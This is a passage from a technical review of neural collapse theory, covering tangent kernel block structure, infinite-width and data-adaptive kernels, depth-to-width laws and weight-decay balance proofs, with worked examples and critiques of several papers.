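| Class average minus overall average | C − 1 | ν_class = τ_d − τ_s + n(τ_s − τ_o) | 40.5 |
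| Sample minus its class average | N − C | ν_single = τ_d − τ_s | 0.5 |

Each eigenvalue of Θ is the rate at which the corresponding part of the error decays. Each eigenvalue of the feature tangent kernel sets how fast the features respond to that part of the error. With the example values, training fits the class means 81 times faster than the individual deviations from them. This ratio grows with class size, from 10.6 for 12 samples per class to about 4,000 for 5,000.

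### Class means and deviations

Let H₁ be the k×C matrix of class means. Let H₂ hold the deviations of the samples from their class means, in coordinates chosen so that H₂H₂ᵀ = CΣ_W, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance. Let R₁ = WH₁ + b1ᵀ − I be the C×C matrix of average errors, one column per class, where b is the bias and 1 a vector of ones. With ν_class, ν_single and τ_o taken from the feature tangent kernel, the flow becomes

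dH₁/dt = −WᵀR₁(ν_class I + nτ_o J),

dH₂/dt = −ν_single WᵀW H₂,

dW/dt = −n(R₁H₁ᵀ + WH₂H₂ᵀ),

db/dt = −nR₁1.

The class means move in response to the average errors, while the deviations do not depend on the labels. Setting τ_d = 1 and τ_s = τ_o = 0 recovers the free-feature model, in which ν_single and ν_class are both 1.

As in the free-feature model, the deviations shrink only in directions that the readout uses. But how fast they shrink now also depends on ν_single, the gap between the kernel's diagonal and same-class values. If the two values were equal, every training step would move the features of all samples in a class by the same amount, so the within-class spread would stop shrinking. A feature tangent kernel that matched the label kernel perfectly would therefore prevent NC1.

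The usual alignment score does not detect this. Seleznova and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine between a kernel and the label kernel. In the example with values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, this cosine is 0.857. Lowering the diagonal value to 0.5 stops the collapse completely but leaves the cosine at 0.857.

### The conserved quantity and the theorem

Seleznova and colleagues show that the following k×k matrix stays constant during training:

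E = WᵀW/n − H₁(I − αJ)H₁ᵀ/ν_class − H₂H₂ᵀ/ν_single, where α = nτ_o/ν_global.

Gradient flow on (ab − 1)² is a simpler example. It can end at any pair of numbers whose product is 1, but a² − b² never changes, so the starting point determines which pair it reaches. For a, b > 0, a start with a² − b² = 0 leads to a = b = 1, the solution with the smallest a² + b², while a start with a² − b² = 8 leads to a ≈ 2.85 and b ≈ 0.35. Similarly, E determines how a network divides the fit between its readout and its features. Seleznova and colleagues liken the effect of E = 0 to that of a joint penalty on the readout and features.

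Besides the block structure, their theorem assumes that the overall mean of the features is zero and that E = 0. Under these conditions the flow leads to NC1 through NC4.

The proof begins with the last phase of training, when the average errors are so close to zero that it treats them as zero. H₁ is then constant, and the H₂ equation and E = 0 together imply that the deviations shrink to zero, which is NC1.

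With R₁ = 0 and a zero overall mean, every bias must equal 1/C, and so WH₁ = I − J/C. Since H₂ has vanished, E = 0 reduces to WᵀW/n = H₁H₁ᵀ/ν_class, which makes the readout parallel to the class means (NC3). Multiplying this by H₁ᵀ on the left and H₁ on the right gives (H₁ᵀH₁)² = (ν_class/n)(I − J/C)². Taking the square root yields

H₁ᵀH₁ = √(ν_class/n) (I − J/C),

which is the matrix of inner products of a simplex frame (NC2). NC4 follows from the other three.

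The theorem holds under weaker assumptions. NC2 to NC4 need only WᵀW to become proportional to the feature terms in E, and NC1 needs only that E has no negative eigenvalues. The four properties also need not occur together. If the overall mean is not zero but all the biases are equal, the centred class means still form a simplex frame, but the readout generally does not align with them.

### What the assumptions already contain

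The condition on E comes close to assuming rank compression. Let u be a direction that the readout ignores, so Wu = 0. If E = 0, then uᵀEu = 0, and since both feature terms enter with a minus sign, both must vanish along u. No feature vector can therefore have a component along u, so the features span at most C dimensions. Because E never changes, this must hold as soon as the block structure sets in. K therefore has rank at most C before the last phase of training begins, and the theorem describes only how the spread shrinks inside those C dimensions. The weaker condition for NC1 has the same consequence.

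An ordinary network does not start this way, because the random features of a few hundred units spread over far more than C directions. A small initialization, as in the simulations by Mixon and colleagues, makes E small but not zero.

E is conserved only if the three values also stay constant over time. If they change, the equation for H₂ still holds, but E can drift. Baratin and colleagues saw the eigenvalues of Θ grow more than a hundredfold before the network fitted its data, and Fort and colleagues saw the kernel keep changing slowly afterwards. Even in silent alignment, the most favourable case, the kernel's scale grows.

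Finally, the two block structures do not fit together exactly. By the chain rule, the block of Θ for outputs a and b contains the feature tangent kernel multiplied by w_a·w_b, where w_a and w_b are rows of the readout. These rows must be orthogonal for different outputs not to interact, but in the collapsed state that the theorem derives, their cosine is −1/(C−1), or −0.11 for ten classes. If both kernels had exactly three values, K would also have only three distinct values, so NC2 would hold throughout training by assumption. These problems have a limited effect because the four equations use only the blocks of the feature tangent kernel. The blocks of Θ are used to argue that the average errors vanish first.

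### Experiments

Seleznova and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet-20 and DenseNet-40 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. Each run lasted 400 epochs with balanced batches of 120 images, momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005. They tried three kinds of initialisation and 20 or 30 learning rates for each pairing of network and dataset. The widest range of learning rates was 0.0001 to about 1.8. They estimated the kernel values from 12 images per class, or 4 for the VGG networks, whose gradients need much more memory.

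Both tangent kernels showed class blocks, and the best-performing models had strong alignment with the labels. Most networks with high test accuracy showed neural collapse, but some reached comparable test accuracy and almost zero training error without it. Seleznova and colleagues conclude that tangent kernel alignment is more common than neural collapse.

They also compared collapsed and uncollapsed networks and found that the proportionality condition on E held only in the collapsed ones. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because NC1 removes H₂ and NC3 makes WᵀW proportional to H₁H₁ᵀ. With a small overall mean, any collapsed network therefore satisfies the condition at the end of training, whatever caused its collapse. A stronger test would be to predict which networks collapse later from the value of E early in training.

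The experiments use weight decay and the theory does not, which further complicates the comparison. If weight decay shrank the readout and the features at the same rate λ, E would decay as e^(−2λt) instead of staying constant. For the schedule used on MNIST, with momentum included, this would reduce E by roughly 6% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by a factor of nearly 800 at 0.01. Real weight decay acts on the weights of the earlier layers, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that networks may reach a small E because of weight decay, whereas the theorem relies on an assumption about the starting point. Runs with different learning rates would then also differ in how much weight decay has reduced E, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

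In a preliminary run with cross-entropy on a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST, a smaller E again accompanied collapse. But the cross-entropy networks collapsed further than those trained with the squared loss, even though their E was much larger, so E cannot be compared across losses. The theory does not cover cross-entropy.

### Where do the blocks come from?

The theory's largest gap, which Kothapalli and Tirer point out, is that it does not explain why the blocks form. In a two-layer linear network, the feature tangent kernel is XᵀX, which training never changes, so it has block structure only if the inputs already cluster by class. In deeper networks the kernel does change, and an explanation of collapse would have to show why it moves towards class blocks.

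Kothapalli and Tirer also object that the analysis is disconnected from the data. It depends on the inputs only through three numbers, which are the same for every pair of classes, so it cannot predict which datasets collapse more. The infinite-width tangent kernel, which ignores the labels, does not solve this problem. They show that, for Gaussian data, it gives no more collapse than the kernel of an untrained network.

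Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their theory. In real networks, the kernel values vary widely within each block. The kernel for one output also aligns more strongly with the labels of its own class than with those of others, so the blocks should differ from class to class. Some features contribute much more than others, and the interactions between different features are not always negligible. The theory also requires classes of equal size.

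They tried to relax the assumption by replacing the three numbers with three arbitrary k×k matrices, which lets features interact. In general, this leaves no conserved quantity of the same form. One still exists if the matrices act like multiples of the identity on the directions in which the errors move the features, though the matrix for pairs from different classes can be arbitrary when the overall mean is zero. Neither version covers within-class variation of the kernel values, which they propose to capture by adding random noise to the equations.

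## 2024–2026: Fixed kernels fail and data-dependent kernels are tried

The free-feature model leaves out the inputs, and Seleznova and colleagues reduce them to three numbers, so neither theory can predict that one dataset will collapse further than another. Kothapalli and Tirer asked whether the kernels of infinitely wide networks, which have explicit formulas in terms of the inputs, could predict this. NC1 depends only on averages of kernel entries, so one can compute it from these formulas for any dataset without training a network. The two researchers found that fixed kernels fail and a kernel that adapts to the data partly succeeds.

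### Two kernels with explicit formulas

Take a network with one hidden layer of k units, inputs of dimension d, no biases, and random first-layer weights of variance σ_w²/d. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum z(x) of its inputs and applies an activation function φ to it. As k grows, the inner product between the hidden-layer features of two inputs, divided by k, converges to an average over the random weights:

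Q(x, x′) = E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))].

This is the feature kernel of an untrained network. Researchers call it the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, because the outputs of such a network follow a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For the ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(z, 0), it equals

Q = (σ_w²/(2πd)) ‖x‖‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

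where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Kothapalli and Tirer also studied erf, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, whose kernel has a similar formula.

The infinite-width tangent kernel of the same network is

Θ = σ_w² Q + (σ_w²/d)(x·x′) Q̇,

where Q̇ is the average of φ′(z(x)) φ′(z(x′)), which for ReLU equals (π − θ)/(2π). As in the two-layer linear network, the two terms come from training the readout and the first layer.

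Kothapalli and Tirer compute NC1 from Θ as if it were a feature kernel. Its features are actually the parameter gradients, which serve as fixed features in the lazy regime. The activations barely move in that regime, so their kernel, divided by the width, stays equal to Q. Neither kernel depends on the labels. Θ could therefore predict more collapse than Q only if the gradients happened to cluster by class more tightly than the activations.

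### The tangent kernel gives no more collapse

The theorem covers the ReLU network and two classes of one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with means μ₁ < 0 < μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. It assumes the classes are narrow enough that every sample has the same sign as its class mean, both classes are large, and the network has one output and no biases. Under these conditions the two kernels have the same expected NC1.

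The proof rests on the angle θ. On a line, two inputs of the same class point the same way, so θ = 0, and inputs of different classes point in opposite directions, so θ = π. Between classes, both Q and Θ are therefore zero. Within a class, Q = σ_w² x x′/2 and Q̇ = 1/2, which gives

Θ = (σ_w² + 1) Q.

One kernel is a constant multiple of the other, and the constant cancels in NC1. The two kernels therefore have the same NC1 for every dataset that meets the assumptions, not just on average.

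This network's features lie along two perpendicular rays, one for each class. As in the earlier example of rays, the kernel has rank two while NC1 is above zero, and here this is true before any training.

For classes of equal size, the calculation gives

NC1 ≈ 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)/(μ₁² + μ₂²).

The printed theorem has (μ₁ − μ₂)² in the denominator because it includes a cross term that is absent from the proof. Simulations with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 0.25 support the proof. The measured NC1 was about 0.11, while the formula above gives 0.125 and the printed one gives 0.0625. The NC1 of the raw inputs is also 0.0625, so the random ReLU layer makes the data less collapsed. It places the two classes at right angles instead of at opposite ends of a line, which halves the squared distance between their centres relative to the spread.

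Kothapalli and Tirer give only an approximate calculation for erf, and it loses the minus sign that the kernel entries between the two classes should have. The evidence for erf is therefore experimental.

### Dimension, activation and class size

The abstract states the conclusion for Gaussian data of any dimension, but the theorem covers only one-dimensional data. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations with two classes, 128 to 1,024 samples and up to 128 input dimensions. Every coordinate had mean −2 in one class and 2 in the other, with variance 0.25.

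With ReLU, NC1 stayed almost constant for Q as the dimension grew but rose for Θ, so the tangent kernel was the less collapsed of the two. With erf it rose for both. The formulas explain the pattern. In high dimensions, noise turns two inputs of the same class away from each other, by about 20 degrees for these data. For small angles, the ReLU version of Q falls with the square of the angle, whereas Q̇ falls in proportion to the angle itself, so Θ loses more within-class similarity. When the number of dimensions and the number of samples are both very large, the formulas with σ_w = 1 give these values of NC1:

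| | ReLU | erf |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Kernel at initialisation, Q | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel, Θ | 0.230 | 0.214 |

Erf gave lower NC1 values than ReLU in every dimension tested. The gap was widest in one dimension, where NC1 for Q was about 0.008 with erf and 0.11 with ReLU. Erf flattens large inputs, so samples far from zero end up with nearly the same features. Trained networks with 500 hidden units also collapsed further with erf than with ReLU.

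When the classes differed in size, the trend with dimension depended on the ratio of their sizes. With four classes centred at −6, −2, 2 and 6, NC1 was lower throughout, probably because the added classes are far from the others relative to their spread.

A low NC1 can also reflect inputs that were already well clustered, so Kothapalli and Tirer propose dividing the NC1 of the features by that of the inputs. For classes centred at −10 and 10 with variance 1, this ratio exceeded 1 for both kernels in high dimensions, meaning the features were less collapsed than the raw data.

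### A kernel that adapts to the data

Q does not change because averaging over infinitely many hidden units removes the data's influence on it. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023), in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning*, keep the width finite and derive a kernel that depends on the labels. They treat the trained network as a Bayesian model with a Gaussian prior on the weights and targets equal to the outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Full-batch gradient descent with a small step size, weight decay and added random noise has the same posterior over networks as its equilibrium distribution.

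For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the unknown is S, the d×d covariance of the weights that feed a hidden unit. At infinite width S is (σ_w²/d)I. At finite width k it satisfies

S⁻¹ = (d/σ_w²) I − (1/k) Tr{A ∂Q/∂S},

where A = (Q + σ²I)⁻¹ (yyᵀ − Q − σ²I) (Q + σ²I)⁻¹ and y is the vector of targets. The kernel Q now depends on S, so the equation must be solved self-consistently. The middle factor of A is the label kernel minus the network's own kernel. Where the labels vary more than the kernel allows, A is positive and the weight variance grows in the directions that enlarge Q there. The pull towards the labels, which Seleznova and colleagues assumed in their tangent kernel, here follows from the training objective.

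The strength of the effect depends on the mean training error times the square of the number of samples, divided by the width. This quantity can be large even in a wide network, so an expansion in powers of 1/width can fail. In a two-layer convolutional network trained on 1,600 samples, a first-order expansion would need far more than 633 channels to be accurate, but the full equations were accurate at 320 and 640 channels.

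In their preprint, Seroussi and colleagues trained 20 three-layer networks on targets generated by a small "teacher" network. The largest eigenvalue of the first-layer weight covariance was two to three times its infinite-width value, and its eigenvector matched the teacher's weights. The other eigenvalues did not change. The researchers point out that this kind of feature learning "does not involve compression", because the network stretches its features along the teacher's direction without shrinking the rest. Stretching can lower NC1 because it increases the distance between classes, but the kernel keeps its small eigenvalues.

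### Where the adaptive kernel matched trained networks

Kothapalli and Tirer solved these equations numerically for erf networks, starting near the infinite-width solution at a width of 100,000 and lowering the width in steps. At width 2,000, NC1 was almost the same as for the kernel at initialisation. At width 500, it was noticeably lower when the data had at least 8 dimensions and 512 samples, and the trained networks showed a similar reduction.

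They then widened the classes by raising the variance from 0.25 to 4. The equations approximated the trained networks reasonably well in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. In 64 and 128 dimensions, the networks' NC1 was almost twice the predicted value.

The equations failed where these wider classes were easiest to separate, so the failure cannot be due to poor linear separability. Kothapalli and Tirer describe the classes as not linearly separable, and the classes do overlap in any single coordinate. But the best linear rule that adds up all the coordinates misclassifies about 0.2% of samples in 8 dimensions and practically none in 64.

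The failure was clearer with unequal classes. As 2,048 samples were split more unevenly, from 768 and 1,280 to 512 and 1,536 and then 256 and 1,792, the NC1 of the trained networks and that of the kernels moved in opposite directions. Kothapalli and Tirer attribute this to the small class having too few samples for the approximations behind the equations to hold.

Neither the matches nor the failures test the equilibrium theory cleanly. Kothapalli and Tirer used plain gradient descent without added noise, mostly for 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁶. Weight decay shrinks the weights by only a few parts in a million over that many steps, so the networks cannot have reached the equilibrium the equations describe. Also, nobody has proved that the equations have a solution or that it is unique, and the user has to choose the sequence of widths by hand.

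### The most probable kernels of a deep network

Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, extended the Bayesian approach to the kernels of all layers at once. Before training, the kernel of a finite network is random, with a variance proportional to 1/width. Training data make some of these kernels more probable than others. The most probable kernel in each layer balances a term from the prior that grows with the width against a term from the labels that grows with the number of samples.

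The result is a pair of equations that run in opposite directions. A forward equation computes each layer's kernel from the one below it. A backward equation passes a matrix K̃, called the conjugate kernel, from the last layer towards the first. For a single output it starts as

K̃ = ½ (K + κI)⁻¹ (YYᵀ − K − κI) (K + κI)⁻¹,

where K is the last layer's kernel and κ the noise variance. This is half the matrix A from the two-layer network. K̃ acts as an error signal for kernels, and without it the forward equation reduces to the kernel at initialisation. Fischer and colleagues also find that networks whose random kernels fluctuate more before training adapt more strongly to the data.

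In October 2026, Gawade and colleagues used these equations to predict how NC1 changes from layer to layer. Below, N is the width of each hidden layer, L is the number of hidden layers, and Cn is the number of samples.

They solve the equations for deep linear networks, which have no activation function, and assume that the input kernel has only three distinct entries, the special case from the section on kernel rank. They look for solutions with the same symmetry in every layer. Each kernel then has one between-class eigenvalue λ_B and one within-class eigenvalue λ_W. NC2 and NC3 are zero for any such kernel, so the theory concerns only NC1.

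For either type of direction, let λ be the eigenvalue of K and λ̃ that of K̃. The equations become

λ(l) = g t(l) λ(l−1) and λ̃(l−1) = g t(l) λ̃(l),

where l is the layer, g the scale of the prior weight variance in that layer, and t(l) = 1/(1 − 2g λ̃(l) λ(l−1)/N) the correction due to learning. Going up one layer multiplies λ by g t(l) and divides λ̃ by the same number, so the product q = λλ̃ is the same in every layer. Substituting q into the definition of t(l) gives t = 1 + 2q/N, which no longer depends on the layer. The factors g cancel in NC1, and therefore

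NC1(l) = NC1(0) × (t_W/t_B)^l.

Each layer lowers NC1 by the same factor.

The labels determine the two values of t. The label kernel has eigenvalue n in the between-class directions and zero in the within-class directions. For small noise κ this gives

t_W = 1 − C/N and t_B = 1 + (r − C)/N,

where r is n divided by the last layer's λ_B. Since r is positive, t_B is always larger than t_W and NC1 falls at every layer. The factor t_W is slightly below 1, so the network does shrink the within-class directions relative to its prior. But λ_W never reaches zero in a finite network of this kind, so the kernel keeps its full rank.

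### The depth-to-width law

The rate r depends on the last layer's kernel, which itself depends on r. Let ρ be the value that r would have without any learning, n/(λ_B(0) × the product of all the g). The self-consistent equation is

ρ = r (1 + (r − C)/N)^L,

and for N > C it has exactly one positive solution, which lies between ρ and C. If N grows while τ = L/N and ρ stay fixed, the reduction in NC1 over the whole network becomes

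NC1(L)/NC1(0) = exp[−W₀(ρτe^{Cτ})],

where W₀ is the Lambert function: W₀(z) is the positive number x for which xe^x = z. Depth and width enter only through their ratio, so a network twice as wide needs twice as many layers to reach the same NC1.

With five classes, 16 layers of width 256 and ρ = 20, τ = 0.0625 and the argument of W₀ is 1.25 × e^0.3125 ≈ 1.71. W₀ is then about 0.782, and e^(−0.782) ≈ 0.46, so about 46% of the initial NC1 remains. The exact equation for N = 256 also gives 46%. In that solution r is about 12.6 instead of 20, because learning enlarges λ_B and so weakens the labels' influence. The between-class eigenvalue is 59% larger than it would be without learning, and the within-class eigenvalue is 27% smaller.

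The value ρ = 20 is only an illustration. In the numerical examples Gawade and colleagues use to check the law, ρ is about 1.4, and about 90% of the initial NC1 remains after 16 layers of width 256. At the largest ratio they tested, τ = 0.25, about 53% remains. The inputs start with an NC1 of 1.7, so NC1 at the last layer is still about 0.9, which is far from collapse. By the formula, a tenfold reduction at width 256 would take about 167 layers.

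The law also answers part of Kothapalli and Tirer's question, because the inputs affect both the starting value of NC1 and the rate at which it falls. Less noise around fixed class centres lowers λ_B(0), which raises ρ and speeds up the fall. Moving the centres apart at a fixed noise level raises λ_B(0) and slows the fall. Features from two datasets with equally well-separated classes can therefore compress at different rates.

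### Comparison with networks trained by noisy gradient descent

Gawade and colleagues solved the full matrix equations numerically at widths from 64 to 512, and the solutions matched the formulas to within 0.004%. This confirms the algebra but does not test whether the equations describe actual networks.

They trained ten linear networks with 16 layers of width 256 for 100,000 steps, using gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. The data were 40 samples from four Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions. NC1 fell more slowly in the first few layers, then by the predicted factor per layer.

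This result supports the geometric fall but not the depth-to-width law. All ten networks had the same depth and width, so the experiment could not show whether only the ratio matters. Its settings also lie outside the formula's conditions, because r is nearly as large as N and the formula needs it to be much smaller. The prior halves the kernel at each hidden layer before the last, which makes ρ about ten million for the average input kernel. If the formula applied, NC1 would then roughly halve at each layer, a much stronger effect than in the numerical examples.

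They also trained three-layer erf networks on a task whose four class centres lie at opposite ends of two perpendicular axes. The input kernel lacks the required symmetry, so NC2 and NC3 are not zero, and the equations hold only approximately. NC1, NC2 and NC3 fell with depth in both theory and experiment. The agreement was best in the first hidden layer, and the trained networks collapsed more than predicted in the deeper ones.

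How far the law holds for deep networks remains open. The equations assume that the width grows while the depth stays fixed, and small errors can add up over many layers. For a deep linear network with one output and no noise, earlier work showed that the exact posterior depends on depth times the number of samples divided by width. The new law does not depend on the number of samples when ρ is fixed, so Gawade and colleagues leave open whether trained networks follow it when this ratio is not small. The ratio was 2.5 in their experiment with linear networks and reaches 12.5 in their numerical examples.

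The equations of Seroussi, Fischer and Gawade and their colleagues describe a posterior over trained networks and contain no training time (the index l counts layers). They give the kernel that noisy gradient descent would have at equilibrium, but not how long it takes to get there, whether NC1 falls before or after the training error reaches zero, or which directions of the kernel shrink first. They also do not apply directly to a run that stops before equilibrium, or to one without added noise, which can still depend on its starting point.

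## 2024–2026: Proofs for whole networks

A network can have a collapsed solution that training never finds. Some proofs show only that a good enough solution is collapsed, while others follow training and show that it reaches one. The free-feature results include both kinds of proof but leave out the inputs and the weights that samples share. Four papers from 2024 onward include the inputs and shared weights, but each restricts the network, the data or the starting point.

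### What a shallow network can represent

In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling (2024) asked whether a real network can produce the features that are optimal in the free-feature model. They studied ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers and no biases, on classes of equal size, with the squared loss or cross-entropy. They penalised the readout and the features instead of the weights of the earlier layers, because this is easier to analyse.

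ReLU features cannot be negative, so the optimal class means are orthogonal vectors of equal length, which become a simplex once the overall mean is subtracted. Non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no coordinate is positive in both, so in a collapsed network each hidden unit responds to at most one class. With one hidden layer, a unit that responds to class c must have input weights β such that, after rescaling,

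β·x = 1 for every training input x in class c, and β·x ≤ 0 for every other training input.

These are n equations and N − n inequalities in d unknowns, where d is the dimension of the inputs. The width of the network does not appear, because the same conditions apply to every unit. If the classes are not linearly separable, there is no solution. If d is smaller than n, there are more equations than unknowns, and a solution exists only by coincidence. If d is at least N and the inputs are linearly independent, a solution always exists. MNIST has 784 pixels per image and about 6,000 images per class, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 5,000 images per class. So, barring a coincidence, a network with one hidden layer cannot collapse either dataset exactly, however wide it is.

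Between these extremes, the answer depends on the noise. For Gaussian clusters, about (C + 1)n/2 dimensions are enough at any noise level. The equations require n dimensions, and each of the (C − 1)n inequalities adds about half a dimension to that requirement. When the clusters are tight, d needs to exceed n only slightly. Hong and Ling checked this with linear programming on two classes of 300 samples. At high noise, solutions appeared at about d = 1.5n, as the formula predicts.

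A second hidden layer removes most of these limits. If the first hidden layer has random weights and a width of at least order N log N (with a factor that depends on the data), and no two inputs are parallel, then that layer's outputs on the training set are linearly independent. In that case, a solution always exists for the next layer.

These theorems show that a collapsed optimum exists. Hong and Ling leave open whether training finds it, and in their experiments it sometimes did not. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 100,000 epochs on two Gaussian clusters centred at distance 1 from the origin. With noise σ = 0.18, the original NC1 measure fell below 10⁻⁴ in every dimension they tried except the lowest, d = 1.1n. With σ of 0.8 or more, it levelled off at about the same value in every dimension, even at d = 4n, where a collapsed optimum certainly exists. They suspect that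 slow convergence or local minima are the cause.

Hong and Ling also prove that a network can collapse on the training set and still have poor test accuracy. For two clusters with opposite centres and d ≥ 2n log n, they derive a minimum test error for any collapsed classifier with two hidden units, which approaches 50% as the noise grows. Most of this error comes from the noise itself. With n = 1,000, the smallest permitted d, and σ equal to the distance of the centres from the origin, the minimum is about 17%, ignoring a correction with unspecified constants, but even a classifier that knows the true centres gets 16% wrong. The theorem therefore shows that collapse does not guarantee good generalisation, but not that collapse makes it worse.

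### Weight decay balances the last layers

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training itself. Its theorem covers deep networks that end in at least two linear layers, counting the readout. An ordinary classifier has only one, so it would need an extra linear layer between its last activation function and the readout. Training uses the squared loss, with weight decay λ on every weight in the network.

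Let V be the weights of the extra layer and Z the matrix of its inputs on the training set, so that Φ = VZ. Let G be the C×N matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Gradient flow gives

dW/dt = −GZᵀVᵀ − λW and dV/dt = −WᵀGZᵀ − λV.

The loss changes WᵀW and VVᵀ by exactly the same amount, because both derivatives contain the matrix −WᵀGZᵀVᵀ and its transpose. These terms cancel in the difference D = WᵀW − VVᵀ, which leaves

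dD/dt = −2λD.

The imbalance D therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt) for any inputs, earlier layers and loss function. Without weight decay, D would stay at its initial value, like the matrix E in the theory of Seleznova and colleagues.

If balance is exact (D = 0), the columns of V span the same space as the rows of the readout W. Every feature vector is a combination of the columns of V, so all the features lie in the span of the C rows of W, and K has rank at most C. W maps different vectors in that span to different outputs. If the training error is also close to zero, samples of the same class have nearly equal outputs and therefore nearly equal features, which is NC1. Then Φ ≈ W⁺Yᵀ, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W.

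Both conditions are necessary for this argument. A low error does not restrict the features in directions that the readout ignores, and balance alone does not make the outputs of a class equal. Jacot and colleagues bound the distance between Φ and W⁺Yᵀ by

r (ε₁/(√n − ε₁) + √(kε₂)),

for classes of equal size, where ε₁ is the size of the remaining error, ε₂ the largest singular value of D in absolute terms, and r a bound on the size of the weights and representations.

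### Four samples with an extra layer

The four samples from the background section illustrate the argument. Their feature vectors are the inputs Z of the extra layer, and the earlier layers stay fixed. Initially, V is the identity, and the readout scores class A as ½ times the first coordinate and class B as ½ times the second. The network then fits every label exactly, but NC1, measured as the trace ratio, is 0.5.

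By symmetry, three numbers describe the whole flow. Let w be the readout weight for each class (initially ½), v the entry of V that passes on each class coordinate (initially 1), and u the entry that passes on each within-class coordinate (initially 1). The loss keeps 2wv close to 1, with a shortfall of at most about λ/4. The readout ignores the within-class coordinates, so only weight decay acts on u. This gives

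v² − w² = ¾e^(−2λt) and u = e^(−λt).

| λt | w² | v² | Two larger eigenvalues of K | Two smaller eigenvalues of K | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.4 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.001, the within-class eigenvalues take about 2,300 units of time to fall by a factor of 100. An error in the outputs would decay at least as fast as e^(−8t), becoming negligible within about one unit. Collapse therefore comes long after the network has fitted its data, as it does in the terminal phase. With λ = 0, the squared loss is already zero, so the network would not change and would stay uncollapsed despite classifying perfectly.

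Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies D by (1 − ηλ)² and adds a term of order η², so the imbalance may stop shrinking at a level that depends on η. In the experiments by Jacot and colleagues, the imbalance fell exponentially, levelled off, and fell again after they cut the learning rate tenfold.

### Why NC2 and NC3 need more

Since Φ ≈ W⁺Yᵀ, the class means are approximately the columns of W⁺. They are orthogonal and equally long only if all singular values of W are equal, which balance does not ensure. For example, if the class coordinate in Z is 4 for class A and 1 for class B, instead of 2 for both, the class means have lengths 2 and 1 after balancing. NC2 then fails even though each class has collapsed to a point.

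Adding linear layers makes the class means more equal in length. In this example, balance spreads the correction equally over all L₂ linear layers, so the class means that reach the readout have lengths 4^(1/L₂) and 1. Their ratio is 2 for two linear layers, 1.41 for four and 1.19 for eight. In general, the condition number of W (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) is the L₂-th root of the condition number of the product of all the linear layers. It approaches 1 as L₂ grows, provided the condition number of the product does not grow as well, and this gives orthogonal class means (NC2) and readout rows aligned with them (NC3). The product must map the features entering the linear layers to the labels, so those features must themselves be reasonably well conditioned.

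Jacot and colleagues give two situations in which they are. One is a global optimum of the penalised loss. Suppose the nonlinear layers can output the labels by themselves, using weights of total squared size c. Setting every linear layer to the identity on C coordinates then gives a perfect fit with total squared size c + CL₂. The optimum cannot have larger weights than this, and a product with very unequal singular values would need them. The condition number of the product therefore has a bound that does not depend on L₂. (The printed theorem takes the root with the number of nonlinear layers, but the derivation gives the number of linear ones.)

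The bound is very loose. For ten classes and five nonlinear layers, it is about 10¹⁴ even if c is zero and a data-dependent factor equals 1. It would then take about 340 linear layers to guarantee a condition number below 1.1 for W.

The other situation is training with a large learning rate η, where the sharpness of the loss tends to settle near 2/η. For a network that nearly fits its data, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel Θ. Each linear layer adds a term to Θ that grows with the square of the condition number of the product of weight matrices from that layer to the output. If all these products were badly conditioned, the largest eigenvalue of Θ would exceed the limit that a learning rate of order 1/L₂ allows. The product must therefore be well-conditioned for at least one starting layer in the first half of the linear part. Gradient flow has no such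 limit, so this mechanism requires finite steps.

### When gradient descent meets the conditions

For NC1, Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent itself produces low error and balance. The proof requires the first layer to have at least as many units as there are training samples, and no layer after the second to be wider than the one before it. The activation function must be smooth with a slope between some positive number and 1, which excludes ReLU but allows a smoothed leaky version of it. The second layer's weights must start small and the other layers' weights large.

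The wide first layer allows the training inputs to have linearly independent representations. Near the starting point, the squared size of the gradient is then at least a constant times the loss (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality), so the loss falls exponentially until it is comparable to λ. This stage takes a time of order log(1/λ), and the weights stay close to their starting values. Balancing then takes a time of order log(1/ε₂)/λ, which is much longer when λ is small. Later work used this result to prove a theorem about the timing of collapse.

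The conclusion is approximate for any fixed λ. Making NC1 arbitrarily small requires letting λ and the learning rate go to zero, and the time needed then goes to infinity.

The theorem about training guarantees NC1 for whole training runs, but NC2 and NC3 have no such proof. The theorem needs a learning rate that shrinks with the permitted imbalance, whereas the sharpness argument needs a large learning rate and assumes that training settles near the edge of stability. The theorem also does not show that gradient descent reaches a global optimum.

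Jacot and colleagues used the squared loss and weight decay to train a fully connected network on MNIST, with five nonlinear layers and one to five linear ones, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with one to six linear layers on top. Adding linear layers brought the class means closer to orthogonality, as the theory predicts. NC1 hardly depended on the number of linear layers, even when the readout was the only one, so real networks do not seem to need the extra linear layer that the proof requires.

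One possible reason is that nonlinear layers can act as if they were linear. As the nonlinear part grew deeper, its layers became better balanced and used their ReLUs less. But the last nonlinear layers, which would have to replace the extra linear layer, always relied heavily on the ReLU.

### Collapse without balance

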